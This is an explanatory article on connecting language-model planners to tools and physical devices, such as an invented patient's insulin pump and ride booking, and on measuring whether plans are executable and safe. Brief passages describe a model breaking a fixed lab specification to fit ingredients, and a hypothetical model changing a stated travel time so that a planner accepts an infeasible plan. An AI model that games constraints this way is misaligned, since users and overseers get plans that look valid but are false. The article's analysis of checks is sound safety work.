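# Language-model planners connected to tools and physical devices: whether their plans can be executed, and whether they are safe

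## What does it mean to connect a language-model planner to tools and devices?

A language-model planner is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that writes plans for other software or machines to carry out. The model produces only text, so engineers connect it to tools and devices by running ordinary programs that treat parts of its output as instructions, such as to look up a record, solve an equation or close a gripper. In 2022, such models mostly picked from lists of ready-made robot skills. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 were issuing low-level robot commands directly in evaluations described in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Other research systems let a model propose insulin doses or direct a car.

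A *plan* is a sequence of actions, written before or during a task, that should lead to a stated goal. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formal definition, in which a planning problem has a set of states, a set of actions, an initial state, some goal states, and a transition function $T$ that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A solution is a list of actions $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}$ that leads from the initial state to a goal state when $s_{i+1} = T(s_i, a_i)$ at every step. Classical planning software is given $T$ explicitly, but a language model relies on what its training text contained about pumps and cars and on what its tools return, which may differ from how the real pump or car behaves.

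### One request, followed to the pump

In an invented example, Dana has type 1 diabetes, so her body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. She wears a pump that delivers insulin and a sensor that estimates her glucose every few minutes. At 11:30 she messages an assistant on her phone to say that she is having pasta at noon and has a dentist's appointment across town at one. She asks it to handle the insulin and get her a car.

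The model receives that message and descriptions of the tools it may call. It writes a plan: read Dana's glucose, look up the carbohydrate in the pasta, calculate a dose, deliver it just before the meal, book a driverless car for 12:25, and read the glucose again during the ride.

Each step needs a tool. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, with the model generating the call and its arguments. For example, the model writes something like `read_glucose()`. The software around the model, called the harness, recognises the call, pauses the writing, runs the program and inserts the result, say 140 mg/dL, into the text. The model then continues writing, without ever having direct access to the sensor, because the reading reaches it only as text.

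Next, a calculator returns a dose and the model writes `deliver_bolus(units=5)`. A bolus is a single dose for a meal. A careful design includes a check at this point. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), the model cannot send commands to the pump, and a fixed program intercepts every dose it proposes. The system in *Guardian Angels in the Wild*, a benchmark built around days much like Dana's, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. After the check, the harness sends the *device command*, a tool call that changes something physical. The pump's motor turns, insulin goes under the skin, and some minutes later the sensor returns a new reading, which the harness adds to the model's text.

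This kind of loop predates the use of language models as planners. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) describes the same loop with conventional control software between the sensor and the pump. Dong and colleagues write one step of the loop as $u_t = \alpha(y_t, o_t)$, where a tool $\alpha$ takes the model's output $y_t$ and the current observation $o_t$ and produces the command $u_t$. The body then acts and returns the next observation. The model's output therefore determines only part of what happens. For example, the pump's interface can determine whether five units of insulin go in at once or over two hours.

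### What each kind of tool adds

Wang, Cheng and colleagues sort tools into perception, action and computation. For planners, it helps to add a fourth kind, a list of what the machine can do.

Some tools supply information about the world, such as a glucose reading, a calendar or traffic conditions. Others list the permitted actions and the arguments each one takes. Dana's car service might accept `book_ride` and `cancel_ride` but have no command to make a car wait outside, and a model that hasn't been given the list may well write `wait_outside` anyway. Both kinds of tool help with *grounding*, which means tying the model's words to actions, objects and measurements that exist in the system it directs. A third kind does computation without changing anything in the world. A solver searches for a plan or a set of values that meets stated constraints, and a simulator estimates what would happen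 if someone carried out a plan. The fourth kind, device commands, is the only one that can act physically, for example by moving a car.

The categories overlap in practice (a database query can read a record or overwrite it), so assessing the risk of harm requires knowing what a particular call does. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label tools as pure, read, write or destructive, and separate destructive tools from write tools by their consequences. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. Delivering an insulin bolus would also count as destructive by that test.

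The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, includes similar labels and treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that these labels are only hints, so a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete files with it. A label can trigger a request for Dana's confirmation, but it can't stop a pump.

### Four claims about a plan

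People who report that a model "can plan" may mean any of four things, each asking more than the one before.

1. The plan is *well formed*: the harness can parse it. Dana's plan fails here if the model writes `deliver_bolus(units="a little")`, since the pump's interface takes a number.
2. The plan is *executable*: the target system accepts every step and can perform it in the state it will then be in. A flawless command to deliver insulin at 11:55 fails if Dana has paused the pump at 11:55 to change its cartridge.
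3. The plan is *goal-reaching*: it is executable and also achieves the goal. Here the failure is a car that accepts the booking, drives the route and drops her at the dentist at 1:20. Some papers call such plans feasible or valid, and others use those words for the second claim.
4. The plan is *safe*: it breaks no stated safety condition at any point while it runs. Suppose the model moves lunch to a café beside the dentist, to be sure of the arrival time, and leaves the dose at 11:55. Dana gets her insulin, her ride, her lunch and her appointment. She also spends 45 minutes in a car with insulin working and no food in her, and her glucose drops below the floor her doctor set.

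The last claim does not strictly imply the others. A plan that does nothing can be safe, so safety is worth reporting only alongside whether the plan reaches its goal. The claim also covers only stated rules, so the café plan breaks none if nobody wrote down a minimum glucose level.

Published scores often cover only the lower levels of this scale. Kovalenko and Redchych note that public tests of tool calling, such as the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, mostly check whether a call is well formed.

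### Preconditions and effects

Whether a plan is executable depends on *preconditions*, the things that must be true before an action can happen, and on *effects*, the things an action makes true or false. The usual notation for both is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 so that an international planning competition could give every entrant the same problems. An action for Dana's car might look like this:

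```
(:action ride
  :parameters   (?person ?car ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?car ?from) (in ?person ?car))
  :effect       (and (at ?car ?to) (not (at ?car ?from))))
```

Before a ride, the car must be at the starting place and the passenger must be in the car. Afterwards, the car is at the destination instead of the start, and nothing else has changed. A *validator* is a program that uses such descriptions to check a plan step by step. It starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions, and applies the action's effects. If the plan has Dana riding before any step puts her in the car, the validator stops at `ride` and reports the unmet precondition.

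Correct notation is easier to generate than a problem that leads to a valid plan. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites results for ViLaIn, a 2024 system that generates PDDL problems. At least 99% of its problems had correct syntax, but in the hardest domain only 58% led to a plan that a validator accepted. These checks took place before any robot moved. A validator also checks only the conditions that someone has written down. The `ride` action above has no condition on Dana's glucose, so a validator would accept the café plan.

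### The whole plan first, or one action at a time

A model can plan Dana's entire afternoon at 11:30, which Cao and colleagues call open-loop planning, or it can choose each action after seeing the result of the last, which they call closed-loop planning. The best-known closed-loop design is ReAct, from 2022, which repeats a cycle of brief reasoning, one action and one observation.

Step-by-step planning adapts quickly. If the kitchen is late, the planner can account for the delay in its next decision, whereas the plan made at 11:30 still has Dana eating at noon. But according to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), an agent that plans only one step ahead has no view of the whole task, which is a weakness when steps depend on each other, as Dana's do. The right time for the dose depends on the meal, and the time of the meal may depend on the car. A step-by-step planner can deliver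 the insulin first and then discover that the only free car leaves immediately. With a complete plan, a checker can at least inspect the steps before the pump runs.

*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running the same models in simulated tasks. In the first, the model chose one action per call, and in the second, it chose a batch of up to five. In the third, it also predicted the result of each action in the batch, and the system discarded the remaining actions when an observation did not match the prediction. The table gives average scores out of 100, with token use relative to single actions in brackets.

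| Benchmark | One action per call | Up to five | Up to five, with expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 88.8 (1.00) | 83.6 (0.57) | 88.6 (0.65) |
| ScienceWorld (science tasks in text) | 89.4 (1.00) | 82.6 (0.41) | 88.9 (0.69) |
| EB-Habitat (household tasks from images) | 66.9 (1.00) | 56.6 (0.38) | 67.8 (0.71) |

Plain batches of actions lose five to ten points because the model writes the later actions before it can see what the earlier ones did. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the plan calls for putting a cup in an oven that turns out to be closed. Comparing expected results with observations recovers nearly all of the loss. With images, though, only about 29% of the compared actions matched, so the system was replanning most of the time. The researchers also point out that a match does not show the strategy was right or prevent irreversible errors.

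A middle course is to write the plan as a program with its own branches and sensor checks ("if the glucose is under 100, wait"). Li and colleagues cite Code as Policies, a 2022 system whose generated programs succeeded on 80% of long tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote its steps in ordinary language.

### Why length matters

Suppose each step of a plan is valid with probability 0.98, independently of the others. A plan of 20 steps is then fully valid with probability $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. At 0.95 per step the figure is 36%, and at 0.99 it is 82%.

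Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can get before its success rate drops to a chosen level $s$, and obtain $H_s \approx \ln(s)/\ln(p)$. For a 50% chance of success, that gives about 35 steps at $p = 0.98$, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999, so small gains in per-step success make much longer plans possible.

Treating errors as independent is convenient, but real errors violate that assumption in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them, on each turn, to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning. When Qwen3-32B had to answer without intermediate reasoning, it was almost perfect on the first turn but fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Planting mistakes in the earlier turns lowered later accuracy further,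 but not in models that reason before answering.

A long task is more likely to succeed if mistakes are caught while they can still be corrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a toy model with illustrative numbers. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an error present has a 5% chance of making the failure permanent. With no recovery, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without permanent failure. If the system has a 25% chance per step of clearing the error, about 60% do.

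### What changes when the action is physical

A planner's mistakes are harder to correct when it controls an insulin pump than when it edits a spreadsheet. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the world. Only some of those changes can be compensated for. Dana can cancel the car for a fee. She cannot take back the insulin, though she can eat sugar to counter it if she notices in time. Software actions such as payments and sent messages can also be irreversible, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a programmer can usually restore a test system by running a command, which is not possible with a physical setting such as a kitchen.

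Li and colleagues cite a benchmark, Embodied First Exam, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of 391 simulated robot tasks working from sensors alone. It solved 53% with unlimited resets to saved states, which physical robots don't have.

Even retrying is risky, because if the pump delivers a dose but the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may deliver another dose. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

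Time also passes while the model computes. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) calls the interval between an observation and the resulting action taking effect the *action age*. For a navigation robot, *One Agent to Guide Them All* (2026) reports average delays per reasoning step ranging from 3.27 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 5.42 seconds with GPT-5.1. Glucose hardly changes in five seconds, but a car at 50 km/h travels between 45 and 75 metres during those delays, so braking cannot wait for a model that slow. *TypeGo* (2026) treats the delay as a lasting consequence of using capable models, and uses fast rules outside the model for reflexes such as backing away from a sudden obstacle.

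Dana's sensor only estimates her glucose, whereas a program can read its own variables exactly. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that artificial pancreas systems guard against erroneous readings, but language models are poor at noticing such errors when the number looks reasonable. Wang, Wen and colleagues review tests with deliberately faulty tools, in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. If the sensor shows 220 when Dana's glucose is really 120, the calculator will return the dose for 220, and a checker that relies on the same sensor will have no evidence that the dose is wrong.

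## How much does it help to tell the model which actions are possible?

The simplest form of grounding limits a plan to actions and objects that exist, which would rule out the `wait_outside` command that Dana's car service lacks. How much the limit helps depends on how often the model would make mistakes without it, and that rate has changed considerably since 2022.

### Mapping free text to the nearest permitted action

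*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested how well GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for writing code, could plan household tasks such as making breakfast. The plans ran in VirtualHome, a simulated household with 42 kinds of action, which combine with objects to give 47,522 permitted steps. The models wrote sensible instructions, but the simulator could seldom run them. For example, a model would write "open TV" where the simulator needed "switch on TV".

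The remedy used a second, smaller language model to turn phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that phrases with similar meanings got similar numbers. For each step of the plan, the planner wrote several candidates in free text. A program compared them with all the permitted steps and chose the closest match, also giving some weight to the probability the planner had assigned to the phrase. It then added the permitted step to the prompt in place of the original wording, so that the planner continued from a step the simulator could carry out. If nothing matched well enough, the plan ended there. The prompt also included an example plan for the most similar known task.

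The table compares the original plans with those from the full method. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task.

| Planner | Executable, free text | Executable, full method | Judged correct, free text | Judged correct, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B | 18.07% | 78.57% | 64.87% | 54.88% |
| GPT-3 175B | 7.79% | 73.05% | 77.86% | 66.13% |

The mapping accounts for only part of the rise in executability. Removing just the mapping from the Codex system lowered executability from 79% to 31%. Removing the matched example instead lowered it to 51%, and executability fell to 55% when the program translated the plan only after the planner had finished it.

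The fall in correctness has at least two causes. The mapping did poorly on compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which no single permitted action covers. Other plans stopped early because the simulator lacked an action they needed. But the standard errors on these scores are five to eight points, so drops of 10 and 12 points are not much larger than chance alone could produce. Plans that people had written within VirtualHome's vocabulary scored only 70%, below GPT-3's free text, so some of the loss probably comes from the vocabulary rather than the mapping.

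Mapping is also risky on real devices, because the nearest permitted action may do something different from the planned step. If `book_ride` were the closest match for "have the car wait outside", the system would book Dana a second car.

### Choosing a skill that can succeed now

VirtualHome's list of actions was the same whatever the state of the house. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, took the current situation into account with SayCan, a system for a mobile kitchen robot with one arm. The robot had a repertoire of trained skills with short descriptions, such as "pick up the sponge". The language model estimated how likely each description was to be the right next step for the instruction. A separate learned function used the robot's camera image to estimate the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot was. SayCan multiplied the two:

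$$\text{score} = p(\text{skill is the right next step}) \times p(\text{skill succeeds now})$$

Suppose someone asks the robot to help with a spill, and the sponge is on a counter across the room. The model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "go to the counter" 0.3. From across the room, the estimated chance of grasping the sponge is 0.1, while the chance of reaching the counter is 0.9. The scores are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the sponge and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the counter, so the robot goes to the counter. Once it is there, the estimated chance of grasping the sponge rises, and "pick up the sponge" can score highest. The robot repeats this process until the highest-scoring option is "done".

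On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the estimate of how likely each skill was to succeed, the planning rate in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. When the model instead wrote free text that was mapped to the nearest skill, much as in VirtualHome, the planning rate was 74%.

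The success estimate raised the share of correct plans most on instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as "put the coke on the counter" when it might already be holding the can. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 18% without the success estimate and 36% with nearest-skill mapping. There were only 11 such instructions, so most of the additional correct plans came from other kinds of request. On plainly worded instructions that spelled out the task, nearest-skill mapping did slightly better than SayCan, with 100% planned correctly compared with 93%.

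A robot can fail to carry out a correct plan. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed a third of them.

SayCan also had no explicit way to tell the language model that a skill had failed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added this information as text. After each action, a detector reported whether it had worked, and a scene description listed the objects present. In some of the 120 kitchen trials, people deliberately disturbed the robot to make its skills fail. SayCan completed 30.8% of the trials without feedback, 48.7% with success reports, and 60.4% with both success reports and object descriptions. On a separate tabletop robot, a planner that received only one list of objects at the start succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating the list or reporting success raised this to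 40–45%, and doing both raised it to 90%, though with only ten runs per task.

People described the objects in the kitchen for the planner, so the 60.4% depends partly on human observation. The planner sometimes ignored even accurate descriptions and proposed skills involving objects that weren't there.

### When the list is too long

A few dozen robot skills fit easily in a prompt, but 20,000 actions do not, so systems with large libraries first search for a shortlist. That search can miss actions the plan needs. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Open Grounded Planning*, using steps from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides. When GPT-3.5 worked from a shortlist that matched the name of the task, 96% of its plans used only listed actions, but ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred them to a reference plan only 44% of the time. Drafting a free plan first and then searching for each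 of its steps raised the preference rate to 60%, but only 69% of those plans used only listed actions, because GPT-3.5 more often included steps that were not on the list.

About 42% of plans passed both tests, whether or not the model was told which actions were possible. A method that repeatedly rewrote each draft plan, replacing invented steps with listed ones, reached 55%. These tests covered only the names of actions, but a device command usually also needs values, such as a dose.

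### Typed calls and schemas

Current systems often use *typed tool calls*, which Li and colleagues describe as one structured call per turn, often in JSON, a text format for labelled values. A *schema* is a machine-readable description of what each call must contain. A schema for Dana's pump might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "deliver_bolus",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
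      "units": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 10}
    },
    "required": ["units"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The checker in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) tests whether the function exists, whether the argument names match with no required ones missing, and whether each value has the right type. Such a check would reject `units="a little"`. The example above also sets a range, so a check that enforced it would reject 50 units too.

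The harness can check a call against a schema after the model has written it, and send back an error if the check fails. It can also enforce the schema while the model is writing, which is called constrained decoding. A model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and constrained decoding rules out every token that would break the schema. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), constrained decoding raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B selected the right tool from 49.5% to 78.1%. On a different test, though, it lowered the reliability score of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because a list of valid names pushed the model towards calling a tool even when none was appropriate. Such unneeded calls are a problem when the tool controls a physical device such as a pump.

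Many of the errors that constrained decoding fixes are formatting errors. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it raised the share of correctly formatted calls from Qwen3-8B by 15.5 percentage points, but the share that matched the expected function and arguments by only 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models in the same test already formatted every call correctly, and constrained decoding did not change their accuracy.

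A badly designed schema can cause failures. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested an interface that merged the tools. Qwen3-30B-A3B succeeded 69 percentage points more often when the harness translated off-schema calls into the corresponding actions and ran them instead of rejecting them. The smaller Qwen3-4B usually failed by calling a tool by its original name. Many of the plans rejected as invalid were therefore reasonable but written in the wrong notation, so a low executability score may reflect the interface as much as the planner.

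Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tried to isolate the effect of the schema by giving one model the same information either as ordinary documentation or as a schema. The schema reduced misuse of the interface but not calls that were wrong in meaning. The model completed no tasks in either condition, so the experiment can't show whether fewer interface errors lead to more completed tasks.

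### A schema in front of laboratory robots

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, used a schema to connect GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

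In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 write a JSON description of a plate with 384 small wells. Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, then tested that description against a schema that covered the plate's layout, the control samples, the number of repeats, which reagents were available and how much of each a well could receive. Ginkgo's software, rather than GPT-5, converted the plates that passed into robot commands, using protocols that Ginkgo staff had written. Because some designs failed the check, the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as they needed.

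OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system tested more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds. The cost of the test protein fell by 40%, from the previous best of $698 per gram to $422. People still prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also reformulated stock solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, bought chemicals GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the cell extract and the DNA.

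The study did not include a condition without the schema, so it does not measure the schema's effect. The cause of the cost reduction is also hard to isolate. Before the fourth round, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the previous best mixture. They switched to the improved extract and DNA at about the same time, and results then improved sharply.

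Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws that the schema had missed in two of 480 plates, after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 changed a fixed buffer volume to make room for other ingredients, which pushed the total above the 20-microlitre specification. The team then added a rule against this. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so the wells ended up with only glucose and ribose as added ingredients and produced no protein. Two in 480 is a low rate, though it counts only the flaws that someone noticed. A bad plate in a laboratory wastes some reagents, but the same mistake in a dose calculation would leave Dana with almost no insulin for her pasta.

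### Home devices, including ones that don't exist

Smart-home tests resemble Dana's assistant more closely because they involve everyday requests and many small devices. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each. Every model received the full list of devices, their current states and their permitted commands. For instance, a sample prompt in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) lists a bedroom light as on, with brightness 65 in a range of 0 to 100. The prompt also includes an instruction to answer `error_input` if a request involves a device or function that does not exist.

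GPT-4o correctly handled 79% of impossible requests about a single device. When a request combined several impossible operations, its success rate was 0%, but including four worked examples in the prompt raised that to 61.86%.

The zero success rate probably exaggerates the problem. A request counted as a success only if every operation in it was right, and GPT-4o scored 55 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit. It would get about that score if it often wrote `error_input` once where the answer key had it two or three times. The large gain from a few examples also suggests that formatting was part of the problem. Requests that mixed possible and impossible operations remained hard even with examples. GPT-4o got 23% of them entirely right and the best model, o3-mini, got 38%, though all of these models are now old.

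Some errors were unrelated to format. When asked to adjust an air purifier in a storage room that had none, GPT-4o issued the command even though its prompt contained the correct device list. Giving a model the list therefore does not guarantee that it will use only the devices on it. A harness that checks each call against the list would block this command, but it would not block a command that operates a real device in the wrong room.

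Li, Guo and colleagues also tried shortening the prompt by retrieving only the rooms that seemed relevant. For 74% of single-device requests, none of the retrieved device states were useful. Performance fell on possible requests and improved on impossible ones, as one would expect if the model treated whatever was missing from its prompt as missing from the house.

*SMH-Bench* (2026) tests newer models and compares two ways of supplying the information. In one, the model receives a summary of the whole home and answers directly. In the other, it starts with a basic list of rooms and devices and queries the simulated home for current states and available commands as it works. The table gives success rates for four of the 13 models, first with the summary and then with live queries.

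| Model | All tasks | Vague requests | Scheduled automations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.2% → 64.3% | 47.3% → 69.3% | 25.3% → 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% → 84.1% | 61.3% → 91.3% | 68.7% → 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% → 85.2% | 72.7% → 92.0% | 70.7% → 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9% → 79.6% | 78.0% → 84.7% | 65.3% → 49.3% |

Live queries helped most with vague requests, such as a complaint that the dining room feels like a steamer, where the model has to investigate or ask the user. They helped the strongest models little overall and made GPT-5.4 considerably worse at scheduling. Working in many small steps gives errors more chances to accumulate, and a capable model can often use a complete summary well. But larger homes were harder both with live queries and with a complete summary. With the summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 95.3% in homes averaging five or six devices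 to 83.8% in a home with 135 devices, and Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 73.3% to 46.7%.

Neither benchmark tests a model without any device information, so neither shows how much the list helps a recent model. The clearest comparisons are still those from 2022, which used much weaker planners. The evidence is too thin to put a number on the gain today, but I think it is fairly clear that recent models need less help with format and just as much help with facts about a particular house, because even a very capable model cannot guess whether there is an air purifier in the storage room.

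### Permitted actions with the wrong value, order or timing

All of these methods test whether an action is available, and some also test whether it is likely to succeed, but none establishes that it is the right action. In *Gecko* (2026), fixed rules caught every structural error in a call, such as a missing argument or a word in place of a number. A second language model checked for values that had the right form but did not fit the task, and it caught only 60–70% of them.

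Dana's pump would accept both `deliver_bolus(units=5)` and `deliver_bolus(units=9)`. Lowering the maximum in the schema would limit the damage from a mistake, but a fixed range cannot account for what she is about to eat. A schema that checks one call at a time will also accept a bolus before the glucose reading that the dose should depend on. Validators and solvers can catch that error, but only with preconditions that link the steps.

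Timing is harder still, because the right moment may depend on something outside the device. Scheduled automations were the weakest category for most models in *SMH-Bench*, even though the devices and commands were available. For Dana, a call for a five-unit dose at 11:55 is valid whether lunch is at noon or 12:45, even though the right time for the dose depends on the meal.

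## How much does it help to give the model a solver or a simulator?

The system needs a tool that tracks what each step changes, such as a solver or a simulator, to ensure that a plan reads Dana's glucose before it delivers insulin. In 2023, language models planned so poorly that either tool could make a large difference. The best models now solve about as many standard planning problems unaided as specialised software does, so how much a tool helps depends much more on the task.

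### Planning without tools

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 small planning problems and checked its plans with VAL, a widely used validator. On average, about 12% of the plans were executable and reached the goal.

One test used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot arm must stack blocks in a given order, with three to five blocks per problem. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems. When the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading words but kept the rules the same, GPT-4 solved one. With random names, it solved none. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which uses only the rules, so the drop suggests that GPT-4 was mostly adapting plans it had seen for similar-sounding problems.

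By 2025 the best models did much better, though unevenly. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models 93 problems written in PDDL. The two best, GPT-o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved 97.85%. Each of the two models solved every Blocksworld and elevator problem but only one of 19 problems about a tidying robot, in which the robot's arm has a short reach and objects block one another.

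In the most recent comparison, a language model slightly outperformed all three classical planners tested. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, some far larger than those in earlier tests, with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt and no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245, and the strongest classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

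Disguising the names also matters less than it used to. With random strings for names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, although GPT-5 fell to 152. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there. But in the four it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names were disguised.

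The table orders the domains by the length of the longest plan that LAMA, one of the three planners, found in each one. Every domain had 45 problems.

| Domain | Longest plan (steps) | Solved by the best classical planner | Solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner (collecting tools, tightening nuts) | 21 | 38 | 45 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 62 | 21 | 25 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 212 | 33 | 30 |
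| Childsnack (serving sandwiches, with allergies) | 252 | 31 | 44 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a grid) | 860 | 22 | 15 |
| Blocksworld | 1,194 | 29 | 34 |
| Rovers (coordinating planetary vehicles) | 1,194 | 34 | 16 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 1,438 | 45 | 36 |

Gemini was well behind in three of the four domains with the longest plans. The exception was Blocksworld, where problems of any size can be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks, and Gemini often used this method. Eight domains are too few to separate the effect of length from other kinds of difficulty, but the pattern suggests that planners still help most when a plan is long and there is no simple method for producing it.

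Each planner ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips. The best planner varied by domain, and running all three would have solved at least 253 problems, more than Gemini did. It therefore makes sense to try the planners first if a problem is already in PDDL.

A validator remains useful even with a very strong language model, because the model can return a plan that looks fine but fails at, say, step 40. By contrast, a classical planner that cannot solve a problem in time returns no plan.

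These results cover only problems in which every fact is either true or false, the planner is given all of them at the start, and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. Corrêa and colleagues did not test plans involving timing or numerical quantities, or ask for the shortest plan. Dana's afternoon involves both timing and quantities, and her glucose changes whether or not the planner acts.

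### Translating the request for a planner

The oldest of the three main designs uses the language model only as a translator. Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff (2026), in *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning*, describe LLM+P, a 2023 system of this kind. It works as follows:

1. An engineer writes a domain file once, listing the actions with their preconditions and effects, such as the `ride` action for Dana's car.
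2. The language model reads the request and writes a problem file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.
3. A classical planner searches for actions that lead from that initial state to that goal.

The planner's answer is correct for the files it receives, so the weak point is the translation. For Dana's message, the model might write this goal:

```
(:goal (and (at dana dentist) (eaten dana pasta)))
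```

The goal doesn't specify times or an order. A planner could satisfy it by having Dana eat at home at noon or take the pasta to the dentist's waiting room. Either plan would pass a validator, because the validator uses the same files.

Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark by Zuo and colleagues, measures this kind of error by testing whether a generated problem file describes the same problem as a correct one. A planner could solve 94.4% of the files that GPT-4o wrote, but only 24.8% described the right problem. For about 70% of the files, then, the planner would have returned a valid plan for a different problem. Newer models probably translate better than GPT-4o, but the error is just as hard to notice when it occurs, because the planner runs normally and its plan is valid.

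In AutoTAMP, a 2023 system for robots, a language model translates the request into temporal logic, a formal notation for rules about time, and a planner computes movements that satisfy it. To catch translation errors before they cause harm, the model checks its translation and corrects mistakes in both notation and meaning. These corrections raised the success rate from 42.7% to 87.7%. But on one task with soft constraints, asking the model to plan directly worked better than translating the request first.

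Basic PDDL also handles numbers poorly. Vieira da Silva and colleagues work with factory equipment, where limits on quantities matter, so they use a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver. It looks for values that meet a set of logical and numerical conditions. In Dana's case, the departure time could be a number that must fall after lunch and at least 25 minutes before her appointment.

If no plan exists, this solver returns a minimal set of conflicting conditions. A language model explains the conflict to the user and proposes a change to the stored description of the factory. The system applies the change only if the user approves it, then tries again to find a plan. In 23 test cases, the system handled all four solvable planning requests correctly and gave a concrete proposal for three of the four unsolvable ones. In all five further scenarios in which conditions changed, it reached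 a plan after applying approved changes.

The approval step matters because a model can make a problem solvable by changing the facts. For example, if a ride takes 25 minutes and Dana has only 20, the model could enter 20 as the travel time. The resulting plan would be formally valid, but Dana would miss the appointment.

### Proposing a plan and revising it after objections

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that translation makes too little use of what language models know. In their LLM-Modulo design, the model writes the plan itself and other programs check it for faults.

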